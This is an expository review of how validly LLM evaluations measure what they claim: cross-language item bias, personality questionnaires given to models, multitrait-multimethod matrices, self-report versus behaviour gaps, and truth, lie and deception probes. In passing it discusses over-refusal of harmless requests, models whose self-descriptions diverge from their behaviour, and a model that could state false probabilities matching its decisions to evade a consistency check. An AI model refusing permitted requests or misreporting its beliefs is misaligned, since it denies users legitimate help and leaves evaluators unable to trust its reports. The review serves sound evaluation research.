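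Even with widespread DIF, a test may rank models consistently, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Dhar and colleagues selected half the questions by their difficulty in one language, then compared models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on the full test, both in a second language. Among models not used to choose the questions, the median rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. But the half is part of the full test, and the overlap itself raises the correlation. Within one language, a random half of MGSM gave a correlation of about 0.96. The result is useful for shortening a benchmark, but it doesn't show that models rank the same in English and Swahili.

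### Human questionnaires given to models

Personality questionnaires often contain opposed items, such as one about being talkative and one about being quiet, and reverse the scoring of one of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that contradicts itself by answering 4 to both gets 4 for the first and 6 − 4 = 2 for the second, an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are also close to the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, so the model's average would look much like an ordinary person's. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had already reported such contradictory answers in instruction-tuned models.

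Comparing loadings is a better test. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire 100 times. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The item about being inventive loaded 0.60 on openness in a human sample. In GPT-4, it loaded 0.25 on openness and below 0.30 on each of the other four traits. Openness therefore explained about 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to this item and 6 percent in GPT-4's. The researchers had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

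Besides having different loadings, the human sample shows how 470 people differ from one another, whereas the repeated runs show how one model's answers vary at random. Each run also kept the earlier answers in the prompt, so one unusual answer could influence the next. The result is good evidence against interpreting GPT-4's random variation as variation in human personality, but weaker evidence on whether different models have different personalities.

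Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) studied 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. Four of the five personality traits had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another, so they were effectively one trait. This is a failure of configural invariance, because items that measure separate traits in people don't do so in models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Instruction-tuned models tended to have more socially desirable scores than their base versions. The merged trait might therefore be a tendency to describe oneself favourably, although the correlations alone can't establish that.

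Simple format changes can alter the answers too. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the items were rephrased. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 percent on the racism questionnaire.

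Sexism and racism scores nevertheless had a rank correlation of 0.47, in line with human studies, and Jung and colleagues take this to confirm the expected relationship. With 17 models, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.77. Both scores also come from questionnaires with numbered answer options, so a tendency to choose low numbers could produce a correlation even if sexism and racism were unrelated.

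### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate agreement due to a shared construct from agreement due to a shared method. A researcher measures several constructs, each by several methods, and arranges the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For example, one model might make statements about 500 claims, sometimes with a reason to lie. The constructs are how strongly the model believes each claim and how honest its statement about it was.

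| Method | Belief | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Score of a truth probe | Score of a lie probe, reversed |
| Direct question | "Is this claim true?", asked without pressure | "Were you being honest?" |
| Behaviour | Whether the model relies on the claim in another task | Whether it repeats its statement when it has nothing to gain from lying |

The correlations in the next table are invented.

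| | Belief, probe | Honesty, probe | Belief, question | Honesty, question | Belief, behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty, probe | 0.55 | | | | |
| Belief, question | **0.60** | 0.15 | | | |
| Honesty, question | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.45 | | |
| Belief, behaviour | **0.50** | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.10 | |
| Honesty, behaviour | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.15 |

The bold values are correlations between different measures of the same construct. Campbell and Fiske required these to be clearly above zero, which psychologists call convergent validity. For discriminant validity, they also required these correlations to be higher than those between different constructs, even constructs measured with the same method.

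In the example, measures of belief agree fairly well across methods, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.60, but measures of honesty agree poorly. The lie probe correlates at 0.55 with the truth probe but at most 0.30 with the other measures of honesty, so much of its score probably comes from something that both probes detect, such as the likelihood of the text. A researcher with only the three measures of honesty would see weak positive correlations and might attribute their weakness to noise.

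This works only if the methods are distinct. Two probes that read the same activations count as one method, even if they were trained on different data. The matrix also can't replace an invariance test, because correlations, like AUROC, don't change when the intercept shifts.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to the personas that models adopt when they simulate users. On the main dataset, different measures of the same personality trait had an average correlation of 0.73, and 99 percent of the correlations were significantly above zero. Only 71 percent exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and 68 percent met every criterion. Nearly all the measures would have passed a test of convergence alone, including many that don't distinguish one trait from another.

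### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Human questionnaires may fail on language models because they cover human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tried to rule this out by writing 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis yielded five traits, and the final scales contained 100 items.

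These scales were very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items on a scale agree, of at least 0.93 for each trait. The loadings were almost the same in the two halves of the data, but both halves came from the same 25 models. The match therefore shows that those models answered consistently, not that the structure would hold for new ones. In a harder test, which left out one developer's models at a time, the traits mostly stayed the same, but verbosity changed a great deal without OpenAI's four models. The five-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of about 0.65.

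To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated them all on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
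| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the clearest example of the mismatch because people and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

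Verbosity seems to be an exception, but its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and it is the trait whose structure depended on one developer. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's answers.

On responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with LLM judges than with people. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits), so it needs replication. If it is real, self-reports and LLM judges may both reflect the same idea of what a good assistant is like, and a researcher who validated one against the other would be measuring that idea. Even two kinds of self-report about the same habit, direct statements and short scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07.

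Jung and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They had models write reference letters for male and female candidates and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in these tasks. This may be because a blunt question about women or Black people activates safety training that a request for a letter does not.

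These findings cast doubt on using a question such as "Are you an honest assistant?" to validate an honesty probe. They don't imply that models' answers about facts are equally uninformative. "I tend to be cautious" describes the model's own habits, whereas "Canberra is the capital of Australia" only requires the model to report what it represents about Australia.

### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

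Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the multitrait-multimethod matrix to 56 capability and safety benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and correlated their rankings of the models. To avoid treating related models as independent evidence, they calculated confidence intervals for these correlations by resampling whole model families.

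Capability benchmarks had poor discriminant validity, since reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Safety benchmarks had poor convergent validity, since correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were often weak and sometimes negative. The researchers note that a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad.

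A single item can show how a benchmark comes to measure something other than what it was designed to measure. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is sexist or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

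Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14. When they distinguished only between scoring by an LLM judge and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the one for concept fell to about zero. However, if LLM judges scored mainly refusal benchmarks, part of the apparent effect of format could come from differences between refusal and reasoning. A fairer design would score the same models' answers on each concept in every format.

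Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) are a more encouraging example. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as expected if some models are simply more cautious. Using separate scores for the two instead of a single score improved predictions of individual answers more than it did for any other pair. An honesty evaluation could similarly use one score for lies that a probe misses and another for honest statements that it flags.

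### How format changes stated confidence and belief

Researchers often ask a model to rate how sure it is and treat the number as its degree of belief. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models about the same answers in three formats. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, the second offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

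| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum before collecting the data. Part of the failure comes from the narrow range of the numbers, 87 percent of which were 90 or higher, because a narrow range limits any correlation. But that can't explain the weak agreement between the other two formats. The answer-or-pass decisions are also hard to reconcile with the numbers. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that was truly 90 percent sure should never pass, yet the models passed on 27 percent of the questions they had given a number of 90 or more.

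The study also trained probes to predict whether repeated answers to the same question would vary, rather than whether an answer was right. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with the probe scores (0.09). After the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83, but they attribute most of this to differences in difficulty between the sets. On questions about simple facts, a classifier using only the question's words often matched the probe at the layer where the probe first became useful. The weak correlation is therefore not a clean test of whether stated confidence agrees with an internal belief.

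Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, studied beliefs during a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. The game records which piece has royal status, so the researcher can score the model's stated probabilities against the truth. Asking for a few likely pieces and one combined probability for the rest produced usable answers 90 percent of the time. Asking for a probability for every piece produced them 25 percent of the time, mainly because the model left out pieces or listed ones no longer on the board.

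Supplying the list of pieces helped, but the order of the list affected the answers. Even when the model had to name each piece next to its probability, reordering the list moved an average of 18 percentage points of probability from some pieces to others. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation between runs.

Changes that evaluators might not report can matter as much as the choice of model. Joshi measured how much a model's squared error exceeded that of uniform guessing. Rebuilding the evaluation with six changes to the set-up lowered this excess by 0.043 for the same Gemini model on the same day, though the design can't determine which of the changes caused the drop. Two different Gemini models tested with the rebuilt version differed by about 0.037.

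A stated probability can also disagree with what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Let p be the stated probability, A the decision and Y whether the patient really has the disease. If p contains everything the model used to judge the disease's probability, then

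P(Y | p, A) = P(Y | p)

This has the same form as measurement invariance. Once someone knows the stated probability, the decision should give no further information about the patient.

All 16 combinations of model and dataset violated this condition. For Llama-4 Scout, knowing the decision reduced the squared error in predicting the disease by an average of 15 percent. The reduction was 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and the confidence interval included zero for DeepSeek-R1 and one of those GPT-5 versions. Rounding could explain a small violation. If a model states 65 percent for two patients but acts on 62 percent for one and 68 percent for the other, its decisions will contain extra information even though it isn't concealing anything.

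Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and found a clear violation in only one of the 16 cases. Stated probabilities thus seem to be an incomplete but useful measure of the beliefs behind these decisions, at least for the stronger models. The test can't rule out deception, because a model could state false probabilities and make decisions to match them.

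### What carries over to probes

The several-probes design mostly avoids the difficulty of defining a population of language models, because propositions take the place of persons and a researcher can write thousands of them. But propositions can be related to one another, as models in the same family are. The 1,500 claims in the eight-language experiment by Ahmad and colleagues came from 18 templates, so a confidence interval for a probe's loading should come from resampling whole templates, just as one for a benchmark should come from resampling whole model families.

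Probe researchers can use truth labels instead of anchors picked for their stability if the model knows the facts. They could also test the same translated statements for DIF in both the models' answers and the probe scores. If a statement showed DIF in both, the cause would probably be a bad translation or missing knowledge, whereas DIF in only the probe scores would more likely be due to the probe.

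The instability of discrimination does not carry over directly to probe loadings. A benchmark question's discrimination is how well it separates strong models from weak ones, while a probe's loading is how well its scores separate true statements from false ones within a single model. If every model knows that Paris is in France, a question about it barely separates the models, but a truth probe can still respond strongly to the statement.

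The order of answer options could affect a probe that reads the activation just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, but not a probe that reads a bare statement, which has no options. A truth probe that gives a high score to both a statement and its negation has the same fault as a model that agrees it is both talkative and quiet, and the probe's average score over all statements may still look normal.

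Format effects also limit how well a probe can do in a validation study. Suppose the label and the answer-or-pass format in the confidence experiment measured the same belief equally well, with independent errors. Since they correlate at 0.25 with each other, each would correlate at √0.25 = 0.5 with the belief. A perfect probe would also correlate at only 0.5 with either format, and a researcher might wrongly reject it. Averaging several formats would help, but only if they all measure the same belief.

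Agreement among probes is weak evidence of validity for the same reason that the self-report scales were misleading. Six of the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues compared had an average correlation of 0.85. Treated as six items on one questionnaire, they would have a Cronbach's alpha of

6 × 0.85 / (1 + 5 × 0.85) = 0.97

which is as high as the best of Contreras's scales, most of which had little relation to behaviour. Adding a seventh probe would raise alpha slightly. An evaluator would learn more from adding a different kind of measure, such as whether the model acts on the belief in another task.
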